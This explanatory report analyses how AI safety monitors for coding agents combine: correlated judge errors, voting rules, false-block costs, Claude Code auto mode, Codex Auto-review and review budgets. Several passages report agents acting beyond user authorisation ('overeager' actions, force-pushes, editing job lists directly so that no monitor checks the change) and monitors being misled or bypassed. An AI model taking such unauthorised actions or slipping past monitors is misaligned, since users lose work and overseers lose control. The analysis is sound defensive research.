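The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. On Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if wrong answers were random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where questions have more options, the rate was 42 percent,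 compared with 13 percent by chance.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after they controlled for shared developers and similar sizes. Buying from two vendors doesn't guarantee different mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both missed. A shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard but by only 2 on Helm.

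These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often both are wrong. A monitor that can only allow or object has one way to be wrong about a given action, so two such monitors that are both wrong always agree. The leaderboard results suggest that models often go wrong for the same reason, but an operator can't use 60 percent as the value of ρ in the formula.

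Accurate models often agree because they are usually right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity beyond chance rose with capability. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind companies use as monitors.

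A newer paper, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), measures ρ directly, using models as judges. The models chose the better of two responses, and the study compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across all six frontier judges, pairs from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

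The errors of a frontier judge and a small model with downloadable weights had a correlation of only 0.07, but such small models were wrong about 34 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the frontier judges. If monitors had these error rates on both harmful and harmless actions, then by the formula a frontier monitor and a small one would together miss 4.8 percent of harmful actions, slightly better than the 5.5 percent for two frontier monitors. But under the any-monitor rule, the mixed pair would block 40 percent of harmless actions, compared with 16 percent for the frontier pair.

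Several papers use ρ to convert n judges into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, comparing their answers with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise the effective number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

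The miss rate under the any-monitor rule depends on how often every judge is wrong at once. The effective number doesn't measure this, because it describes how much information an average of votes contains. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Differences in item difficulty, as measured by disagreement among the humans, explained at most 14 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

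Giving one model several sets of instructions is the cheapest way to get several monitors, but evidence is mixed on how much difference this makes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of models and instructions as judges. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and changing the instructions helped little compared with changing the family. The panel still did better than any single judge. Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges built on the same small model were slightly less correlated than judges built on different models on one data set, but more correlated on another.

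Monitors of different designs may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They gave three language models the 84 cases that a decision model called Jev got wrong with the most confidence. The language models repeated Jev's error in 96 percent of their verdicts, compared with the 50 percent expected if errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent.

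Some of these errors may reflect disagreement over the correct label. Where cases had several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The Decider's training may also explain some of the overlap, because an OpenAI model related to one of the three language models labelled part of its training data. The overlap limits how much a second model can improve accuracy. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed a decision model's uncertain cases to one of the three language models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points above the best single judge, although this usually cut costs.

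*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more encouraging results from combining a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, with a classifier that reads the conversation from outside. Scores from the probe and an outside classifier were less correlated than scores from two outside classifiers, and combining the probe with an outside classifier worked better than combining two outside ones. A plausible explanation is that the probe receives different information, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch gave all their judges the same texts. Ferrando's two monitors, which complemented each other perfectly, also had different information.

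### Fifteen models and one right answer

Voting can fail to use much of what a group of models knows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 percent correctly. A majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

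Majority voting did worse than the best model because the other models outvoted it, often by making the same mistake. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Missing information was an obvious common cause of errors on three of the ten hardest questions. Two depended on a government resolution that none of the models had received, and the third on a court ruling from after their training.

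Under the any-monitor rule, a single objection blocks an action, whether the objection is right or wrong. Suppose 15 monitors judged actions as accurately as these models answered questions, with the same overlap in their mistakes on harmful and harmless actions. The rule would stop 98.4 percent of harmful actions, because at least one monitor would correctly object. A harmless action would run only if all 15 monitors judged it correctly. All 15 models were right on just 31.1 percent of the questions, so the rule would block the other 68.9 percent of harmless actions.

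The table applies these rates to 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 90.5 | about 9,500 |
| Any of 15 | 98.4 | about 68,800 |

The other 14 monitors would stop about eight more harmful actions, with some 7,500 false blocks for each one. To reach the 98.4 percent without those false blocks, an operator would have to know which monitor to believe on each action, and would then have little need for the monitors. Real monitors can have different error rates for harmful and harmless actions, and an operator can set stricter thresholds for blocking, but would then miss some of the harmful actions that only one monitor catches.

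Leong found a similar limit with far fewer detectors. The best of three detectors caught 46 of 49 changes in the data reaching a safety classifier. The best pair caught 48 when either could raise an alarm, and adding the third detector did not increase that number.

### When shared errors help

When any one monitor can block an action, a second monitor adds less protection the more its misses overlap with the first's. Overlap in their false blocks reduces the total number of harmless actions blocked, because ten monitors that object to the same action still block it only once. The best partner for an existing monitor would therefore catch different harmful actions but object to the same harmless ones. Goel and colleagues make a similar point about safety measures in general, which combine well if their benefits are uncorrelated and their side effects are correlated.

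Karne's monitors overlap moderately in their false alarms, which is the useful kind of overlap. Applying the formula to the pairs' false-alarm rates gives correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

In other tasks, models raise very different false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five models search logs of computer activity for signs of an attack. Of the distinct false alarms, 350 came from only one or two models each, while 19 came from four or more. An any-monitor rule would have acted on every false alarm. Requiring three models to agree would have removed the 350, though it might also have missed real attacks that only one or two models noticed. The benchmark didn't compare the models' misses, which often leave no output to analyse.

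For 18 of the 19 widely shared false alarms, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files or tasks, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". A quorum of monitors would still act on most of these false alarms. Changing the format of the logs did more to reduce the overlap. Of 75 false alarms on cases available in two formats, only one appeared in both.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives a rule for combining two monitors. Accepting a flag from either one helps if they miss different cases, while requiring both to flag a case helps if they raise different false alarms. In its experiment, one monitor used a model's internal features and caught every target case but raised some false alarms. The other, a hand-written rule, raised no false alarms. Requiring both to flag a case removed the false alarms without losing detections, while accepting a flag from either was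 no better than using the internal monitor alone.

Operators therefore need to measure overlap separately on harmful and harmless actions. The ρ in the studies of judges pools every kind of error, so two judges with a ρ of 0.4 could work well or badly together under an any-monitor rule. Measuring overlap in misses also takes many harmful examples. On a test with 100 harmful actions, two monitors that each miss 20 percent will miss four of the same actions on average if their misses are independent, and between five and six if ρ is 0.1. Chance moves the count by about two, so the test can't reliably tell these cases apart.

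### When safeguards change each other's inputs

If every monitor judges the same action, the combined false-block rate depends only on each monitor's own errors and how much those errors overlap. This may not be true if one component changes what another receives, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with seven safeguards around a chatbot.

The stack included two filters for unusual text, a separate model that classified requests, and two probes that read the chatbot's internal states. The other two safeguards changed how the chatbot produced its answer. One added an instruction encouraging it to refuse harmful requests. The other made four copies of the request with some characters altered, collected an answer to each, and returned one of the refusals or one of the replies, depending on which were in the majority.

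Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt went unanswered, whether a safeguard blocked it or the chatbot declined. They ran each safeguard alone, counted the prompts that at least one refused, and then ran the complete stack. The first set of prompts were harmless counterparts to harmful requests, and the second came from a benchmark for excessive refusal, so both were harder than ordinary traffic.

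| False refusals | 100 matched prompts | 400 further prompts |
|---|---|---|
| If refusals overlapped completely | 39% | 86% |
| Single-safeguard results combined | 60% | 90% |
| If refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| Complete stack as run | 83% | 99.5% |

On the first set, combining the results of the individual safeguards gives a refusal rate of 60 percent, well below the 81 percent expected if the safeguards were independent, so overlap seems to prevent many refusals. Much of this gap comes from the chatbot itself, which refused 8 percent of the prompts with no safeguards. Those refusals appear in every safeguard's results, and the independence calculation counts them as seven separate risks. Counting them once, assuming each safeguard left them in place, lowers the 81 percent to about 68 percent. The refusals that the safeguards themselves added therefore overlapped only modestly.

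The complete stack refused all 60 prompts that at least one safeguard had refused when tested alone, and another 23 that none had. Correlation between monitors can't explain those 23, because a pure any-monitor rule lets through a prompt that every monitor allows. They come from the two components that alter the chatbot's input. A chatbot may answer a borderline prompt under the stricter instruction, and also answer altered copies of it without that instruction. In the complete stack, it receives the altered copies and the stricter instruction together, and may refuse most of the copies. The probes then read internal states that the other safeguards have changed.

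On harmful requests, combinations of safeguards generally protected less well than expected from testing each safeguard separately. The chatbots were also old and small. The figures in the table come from Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters. The other chatbot, Llama 2 of the same size, refused half of the matched prompts without any safeguards and all of them with the full stack, so its results couldn't show whether the safeguards interacted. The exact percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the way the extra refusals arise doesn't depend on the model's age.

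An operator can avoid this effect by giving every monitor the same unaltered action and combining only their verdicts. This is harder over a whole task if a monitor can send the agent a warning, as in MAS-Guard, because the warning changes the agent's next actions, which the other monitors then judge. Testing each monitor alone on recorded actions would not reveal the false blocks that result.

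## What does a false block cost, and how do deployed systems reduce it?

Almost every monitor adds some false blocks, so an operator has to decide whether the harm a monitor prevents justifies them. That depends on how rare harmful actions are and how disruptive a false block is. Makers of coding agents have tried several ways to make false blocks rarer or less disruptive, but most of them let some extra harm through.

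### When another monitor is worth adding

Call the base rate π, the average cost of a harmful action that runs H, and the average cost of a false block F. Suppose a new monitor lowers the combined miss rate by Δm and raises the combined false-block rate by Δf. Out of N actions, πN are harmful, and the new monitor stops a further πNΔm of them, which saves πNΔm × H. The other (1 − π)N actions are harmless, and it blocks a further (1 − π)NΔf of those, at a cost of (1 − π)NΔf × F. N cancels, so the monitor is worth adding if

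π × H × Δm > (1 − π) × F × Δf

or, rearranged,

H / F > (1 − π)Δf / (πΔm)

The right-hand side is the number of false blocks for each additional harmful action stopped. For the three example monitors, the numbers were 12, 62 and 306 when one action in 1,000 was harmful. If one in 10,000 is harmful, each number is about ten times as high.

| Monitor added | Fall in misses | Rise in false blocks | Harm must cost more than |
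|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 points | 1.00 point | 125 false blocks |
| Second | 16 points | 0.99 points | 619 false blocks |
| Third | 3.2 points | 0.98 points | 3,063 false blocks |

If a false block wastes an hour of a developer's time, the third monitor is worth adding only if the average harmful action does harm equivalent to losing more than 3,063 hours of work, about a year and a half for one person. If a false block wastes a minute, the threshold falls to 51 hours. An operator who reduces the time lost to each false block can therefore justify using more monitors.

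H should be the average cost of the harmful actions that the new monitor catches and the others miss. A monitor that recognises only attempts to wipe a production database may lower the miss rate very little and still be worth having. The condition also leaves out the cost of running the monitor. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the first monitor makes 12,500 checks for each harmful action it stops. If each check delays the agent by three seconds, the agent waits more than ten hours for each harmful action stopped.

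### Denials that let the agent continue

The cost of a false block depends mostly on what happens next. If it ends the session, the user loses whatever the agent would have done afterwards, which could be a whole night's work. If the agent receives the denial with a reason, it can often reach the same goal another way. Let R be the cost of a retry, S the cost of a stopped session and r the chance that the agent recovers. Then

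F = R + (1 − r)S

If a retry takes a minute and a stopped session loses an hour, F, the average time lost to a false block, is 61 minutes when the agent never recovers and 7 minutes when it recovers nine times out of ten.

Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions. If errors were independent and every denial ended the session, 55 percent of harmless 200-action tasks would not finish. Anthropic says Claude Code can tolerate the classifier's mistakes because a denial does not have to end the session.

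A system that fixes an agent's permissions in advance has no such second chance. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that decide which permissions a task needs and remove the rest. One built on the language model RoBERTa-large removed at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks, and one built on Claude Haiku did so in 11 percent. With strict enforcement, those tasks fail. The Haiku classifier made this error less often, but it also left agents with more permissions they didn't need.

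Letting the agent continue after a block is also risky, because an agent attempting something harmful can try again. If a monitor missed 17 percent of attempts and its errors were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 43 percent of the time. Real retries resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but both Anthropic and OpenAI still stop an agent after repeated denials.

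### Claude Code: checking the flagged actions twice

Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier. An action goes through up to four steps.

1. If the action only reads or searches, or if one of the user's narrow allow-rules covers it, it runs without a check.
2. If it edits a file inside the project, it also runs without a check, because the user can review the edit later through version control.
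3. Anything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier's first stage. This gives a yes or no without any reasoning and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the same model judges the same input again, this time with instructions to reason carefully. The action runs only if the second stage clears it.

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

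| | False blocks, ordinary tool calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage releases about 95 percent of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, and about 11 percent of the overeager ones. Under the break-even condition, if one action in 10,000 is harmful, the second stage is worth having unless letting a harmful action through is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false block. If one action in 100 were harmful, that threshold would fall to 77, and a company protecting a production database might do better to block everything the first stage flags.

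Nine of the 52 actions were missed, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but the classifier sometimes treated the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also tried showing the classifier only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages, which missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

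Since those measurements, auto mode has become the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, and the classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it.

Newer tests suggest that auto mode misses fewer dangerous commands. In Anthropic's August 2026 results, it stopped 89 percent of 1,053 planted ones. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic didn't publish a new false-block rate with these figures, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from blocking more.

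### Codex: judging fewer actions

OpenAI's Auto-review uses a sandbox so that most actions don't have to go through the monitor. Inside the sandbox, Codex can read files, edit those in a set folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. The monitor, which is also an agent, reviews any other action by considering what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect. As in auto mode, it gives a reason when it blocks an action.

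Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denials were correct. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1 percent. The remaining 0.9 percent is a rough estimate of its false-block rate. The estimate may be too high, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

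The same approach would greatly reduce false blocks under an any-monitor rule. The three example monitors wrongly block 2.97 percent of the harmless actions they check, or 5.9 in a 200-action task. If they checked only the 7.2 percent of actions that leave a sandbox, they would wrongly block about 0.4 per task. Actions that leave the sandbox are probably harder to classify than average, which would raise that number, but it would still be far lower than without the sandbox.

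The operator gives up any check on harm inside the sandbox, where an agent can ruin the user's source files without asking for approval. For requests that do reach the reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 percent of the main kinds of prompt injection, in which hostile text tries to take over the agent. They warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee, because testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

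### Canary: two votes out of three

*Canary*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, checks material before an agent reads it, such as a change to a software package, and decides whether the agent should see it. A false block withholds a whole document or package, so the agent may have nothing to work on.

An operator first writes a policy that defines harm for the task. A preliminary check that takes little compute can then block obvious cases. Three language models without tools each read the input and return one word, "harmful" or "harmless", and ordinary code counts the votes. Two votes for "harmful" block the input, and two for "harmless" let it through. Any other result also blocks the input.

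Canary normally works as a two-of-three quorum. With three valid votes, two always match, so the last rule matters only when a model fails or returns something unreadable. The input then needs both remaining votes to get through, so either of the other two models can block it, as under an any-monitor rule.

GitHub Next tested Canary on 590 inputs, half of them harmful. Of these, 400 were changes to Python packages and 190 were conversations, some with a prompt injection. The table compares two versions of Canary with a single, more expensive model. Each price weight is the sum of the multipliers that GitHub's Copilot service applied in June 2026 to the models used.

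| Setup | Harmful inputs missed (of 295) | Harmless inputs blocked (of 295) | Tokens read and written | Price weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 3 | 0 | 18.8 million | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini | 4 | 0 | 31.3 million | 12.33 |
| The same, with GPT-5 mini replacing GPT-5.4 mini | 4 | 3 | 29.9 million | 6.66 |

The quorum nearly matched the expensive model for less than half the price weight, though it used more tokens because three models read everything. The top two setups differed by only one missed input, which is too little to rank them. Zero false blocks in 295 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent, more than twice auto mode's measured 0.4 percent. GitHub Next made many of the harmless examples by removing the injections from harmful conversations. These examples test whether the models react to the injection itself,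 but they don't reproduce the variety of ordinary traffic.

### Auto mode on ambiguous requests

The first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced much worse figures than the makers reported. It used 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request covered certain targets, and the test environment also contained similar ones that the agent had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the list also includes jobs for neighbouring tickets and other people's jobs.

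Across these tasks, Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something. The table shows how auto mode handled them.

| Actions | Harmful and let through | Harmless and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were file edits, which skip the classifier. In the test, the lists of jobs and stored files were files in the project folder. When Claude couldn't find the proper command for removing an item, it often edited the list directly, and no monitor checked the edit. Auto mode let through 78 of the 84 harmful actions in the tasks about stored files.

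Ji and colleagues stress that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic counted false blocks on ordinary work, where most actions are clearly acceptable, while Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side so that most decisions would be close. Both results can be accurate. For example, if 1 percent of harmless actions were as ambiguous as those in the stress test and auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of the rest, its overall false-block rate would be about 0.6 percent.

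The harmful actions also came from different sources. Someone had already noticed a problem with each of Anthropic's 52, because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Ji and colleagues counted every action on a target outside the request as harmful, including a precise command to delete one similarly named branch. The classifier didn't see the output of the agent's tools, so it couldn't tell who owned a branch or a job and had little chance of catching many of these actions.

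Auto mode blocked more actions, both harmless and harmful, when the stakes were higher. It wrongly blocked 9.2 percent of harmless actions on low-risk requests and 34.8 percent on requests about production systems or other shared resources. The share of harmful actions it missed fell only from 88.1 to 74.7 percent. Overall, Claude completed 32.8 percent of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 percent with no checks.

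Even so, auto mode made only 22 false blocks while stopping 27 harmful actions. By the break-even condition, it was worth using in this test if a harmful action was about as bad as a false block, because more than half of the actions were harmful. On ordinary work with one harmful action in 10,000, the same error rates would produce about 10,000 false blocks for each harmful action stopped.

The test has weaknesses. It ran one agent model once per request in an artificial environment. A language model labelled the actions, and its labels matched a human's on 44 of the 50 that Ji and colleagues rechecked. The test covered auto mode as of April 2026, before Anthropic changed the classifier's model and gave the classifier more context.

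### Letting the monitor see what a command does

Ferrando proved that no monitor can be right about two cases that look the same to it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a practical version of this problem, with 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless counterpart with the same request and command, but its tool does only what it should.

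Wu and colleagues first gave a language model the full conversation and had it approve or block each command. Harm occurred in 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8 percent of their harmless counterparts. They then ran each command in a sandbox and gave the model a short report of the effects, such as which files had changed, before it decided. Harm fell to 7.8 percent and false blocks to 1.0 percent.

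When the model had to predict the effects instead of observing them, harm fell even further, to 3.9 percent, but false blocks stayed at 61.8 percent. A monitor that blocks readily can prevent harm without good information, but it also blocks more than half of the safe work. Observing the effects reduces both kinds of error, and neither a voting rule nor a stricter threshold can do that when the inputs are identical.

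The Caper system also makes a correct block more useful. In one task, a deployment tool overwrote a source file. Caper reversed the change and gave the agent the reason, and the agent then deployed the project by copying the files itself. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and about 1.5 seconds to a blocked one.

Caper can restore files inside the sandbox, but it can't recall an email or a payment, so Wu and colleagues disabled the network. Their tests didn't include a tool that is harmless in the sandbox but does damage later. They also built the hidden-tool tasks themselves, and these tasks favour a monitor that observes effects.

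The paper provides a second outside test of auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a GLM model as the agent. On SABER, a separate benchmark of 682 coding tasks that invite harmful shortcuts, harm occurred in 14.8 percent of tasks with auto mode, compared with 19.7 percent without an approval step. Safe completions were also lower with auto mode, at 44.0 percent compared with 57.4 percent. Some of that drop may be due to Claude Code's way of running the agent, which the runs without approval didn't use. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with Caper's check, harm fell to 10.0 percent and safe completions rose slightly, to 45.5 percent.

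### When users switch the checks off

Many people avoid the monitors, which the discussion of false blocks so far has not taken into account. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43 percent allowed anything that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python command can delete files or send data just as easily as a shell command. About 62 percent had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or had used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

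OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues write that a sizeable minority of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. They attribute this to frequent approval requests, which also push users into Full Access mode, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything.

Avoidance can easily cancel the benefit of another monitor. If users run a share u of sessions without monitors, and harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, the real miss rate is

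u + (1 − u) × m

where m is the monitors' combined miss rate. The three example monitors miss 0.8 percent of harmful actions. If a quarter of sessions bypass them, 25.6 percent of harmful actions get through, more than the 20 percent that a single monitor misses if nobody avoids it. The third monitor's contribution is especially fragile. It lowers misses from 4 to 0.8 percent, and that gain disappears if its extra false blocks drive just 3.2 percent of sessions to bypass all three.

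No one knows how many users a false block drives away. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures mainly reflect prompts that asked people to approve each action, and these prompts interrupt users far more often than a classifier's denials do. But nearly all of the prompts were for harmless actions, so to the user they were much like false alarms.

OpenAI designed its automatic code reviewer around this risk. The reviewer comments on proposed code changes and doesn't block them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people bypass a noisy defence, and so they accepted fewer detections in return for fewer false alarms. They want each comment to maximise

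P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A review comment is worth making if it is expected to save at least as much time as it takes up. If checking a comment takes ten minutes, a false alarm wastes another ten, and catching a real bug saves five hours, the comment needs at least a 6.5 percent chance of being right. If catching the bug saves only half an hour, it needs at least a 50 percent chance. In practice, developers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments.

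Auto mode in Claude Code is meant to interrupt users less and remove the worst loopholes. While it is on, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, though they apply again when the user switches to another mode. According to Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions included a denial, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that the classifier is working. False blocks alone could equally explain that figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, 10 percent of sessions would include a denial if the classifier judged about 26 harmless actions in each.

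Vorwerck's customers also adjust the checks to the stakes. A Gusto engineer uses auto mode for routine work but approves each tool call by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both accept more interruptions where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

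## How should limited human review be spent?

Every action that a monitor escalates to a person uses part of the audit budget. When harm is rare, most of that budget goes to harmless actions, even if the monitors are accurate.

### Why most flags are false

Bayes' rule, which lies behind the earlier *StepShield* figures, gives the chance that a flagged action is harmful. With π for the base rate, m for the monitors' combined miss rate and f for their combined false-block rate,

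P(harmful, given a flag) = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the share of all actions that are harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged. If π is very small, 1 − π is close to 1, and the result depends mostly on how f compares with π.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is 99 percent accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring the rarity of the disease when estimating that chance.

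Axelsson applied the rule to intrusion detection, which means searching computer logs for signs of a break-in. A small network might write 1,000,000 log records a day, including 20 affected by two intrusions. If a detector catches 70 percent of the affected records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, 58 percent of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2 percent are correct, even if it catches every affected record. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed attacks do. Nobody had yet tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device that was wrong half the time.

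Better software has not removed the problem. Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that it persists, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

### Three hundred reviews a day

Suppose the three example monitors check 100,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and people can review 300 a day. As before, each monitor misses 20 percent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones, and the monitors' errors are independent. The table groups a day's actions by how many monitors block them.

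| Monitors objecting | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 5.12 | 0.1 | 98% |
| Two | 3.84 | 29.7 | 11% |
| One | 0.96 | 2,940 | 0.03% |
| None | 0.08 | 97,020 | 0.0001% |

The any-monitor rule flags every action in the top three rows, about 2,970 harmless ones and 9.9 harmful ones, so about one flag in 300 is correct. A reviewer who picks 300 flags at random will find one harmful action on average, and none on about a third of days. A two-of-three quorum flags only the top two rows, about 30 harmless actions and 9 harmful ones. The reviewer can examine all 39 and still have 261 reviews left.

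The better rule depends on what happens to a flagged action that nobody reviews. The action stays blocked if flags block by default, but runs if a flag only puts it in a queue. The next table assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

| Rule and order of review | Harmful actions that run, if flags block | Harmless actions left blocked, if flags block | Harmful actions that run, if flags only queue |
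|---|---|---|---|
| Any monitor, random order | 0.08 | 2,671 | 9.0 |
| Any monitor, most objections first | 0.08 | 2,679 | 0.95 |
| Two of three, all reviewed | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 |

If flags block actions by default, the any-monitor rule stops nearly one more harmful action a day than the quorum and leaves about 2,670 harmless ones blocked. That is worthwhile only if one harmful action does more damage than about 2,800 false blocks. If flags only queue actions for review, the any-monitor rule with random review is by far the worst choice, because nine of the ten harmful actions run before anyone looks at them.

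Reviewing the actions with the most objections first recovers almost all of this loss. Reviewers find nine harmful actions in the first 39 reviews. The other 261 reviews go to actions with a single objection and uncover one more harmful action about every twelve days. An operator could reasonably use those reviews for something else.

The best order for reviewing flagged actions is different when a flag blocks the action by default. A review can then help only by releasing a harmless action, and actions flagged by only one monitor are nearly all harmless. The reviewer should start with those, beginning where delay does the most harm.

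Counting objections works this well only if the monitors seldom raise the same false alarm. If the false alarms of every pair of example monitors had a correlation of 0.3, about the middle of the range for Karne's pairs, at least 307 harmless actions a day would draw two or more objections, enough to use up the whole review budget. Sorting by number of objections also gives low priority to any danger that only one monitor can recognise. With 261 reviews available for 2,941 actions that draw a single objection, a dangerous action in that group has a 9 percent chance of review. An operator who installed a monitor for one particular danger should give that monitor's objections a separate place near the front of the review queue.

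Automated reviewers can be faster than humans and still receive more cases than they can check. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?* (2026) simulated language-model auditors checking other agents' decisions about who should get scarce resources. As the load grew, the auditors reviewed a much smaller share of the cases, though they judged the ones they reviewed about as well as before. Putting the riskiest cases first recovered part of the lost coverage.

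### How much do reviewers catch?

The figures so far assume perfect reviewers. In its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professionals through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded the answer.

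The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent to 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

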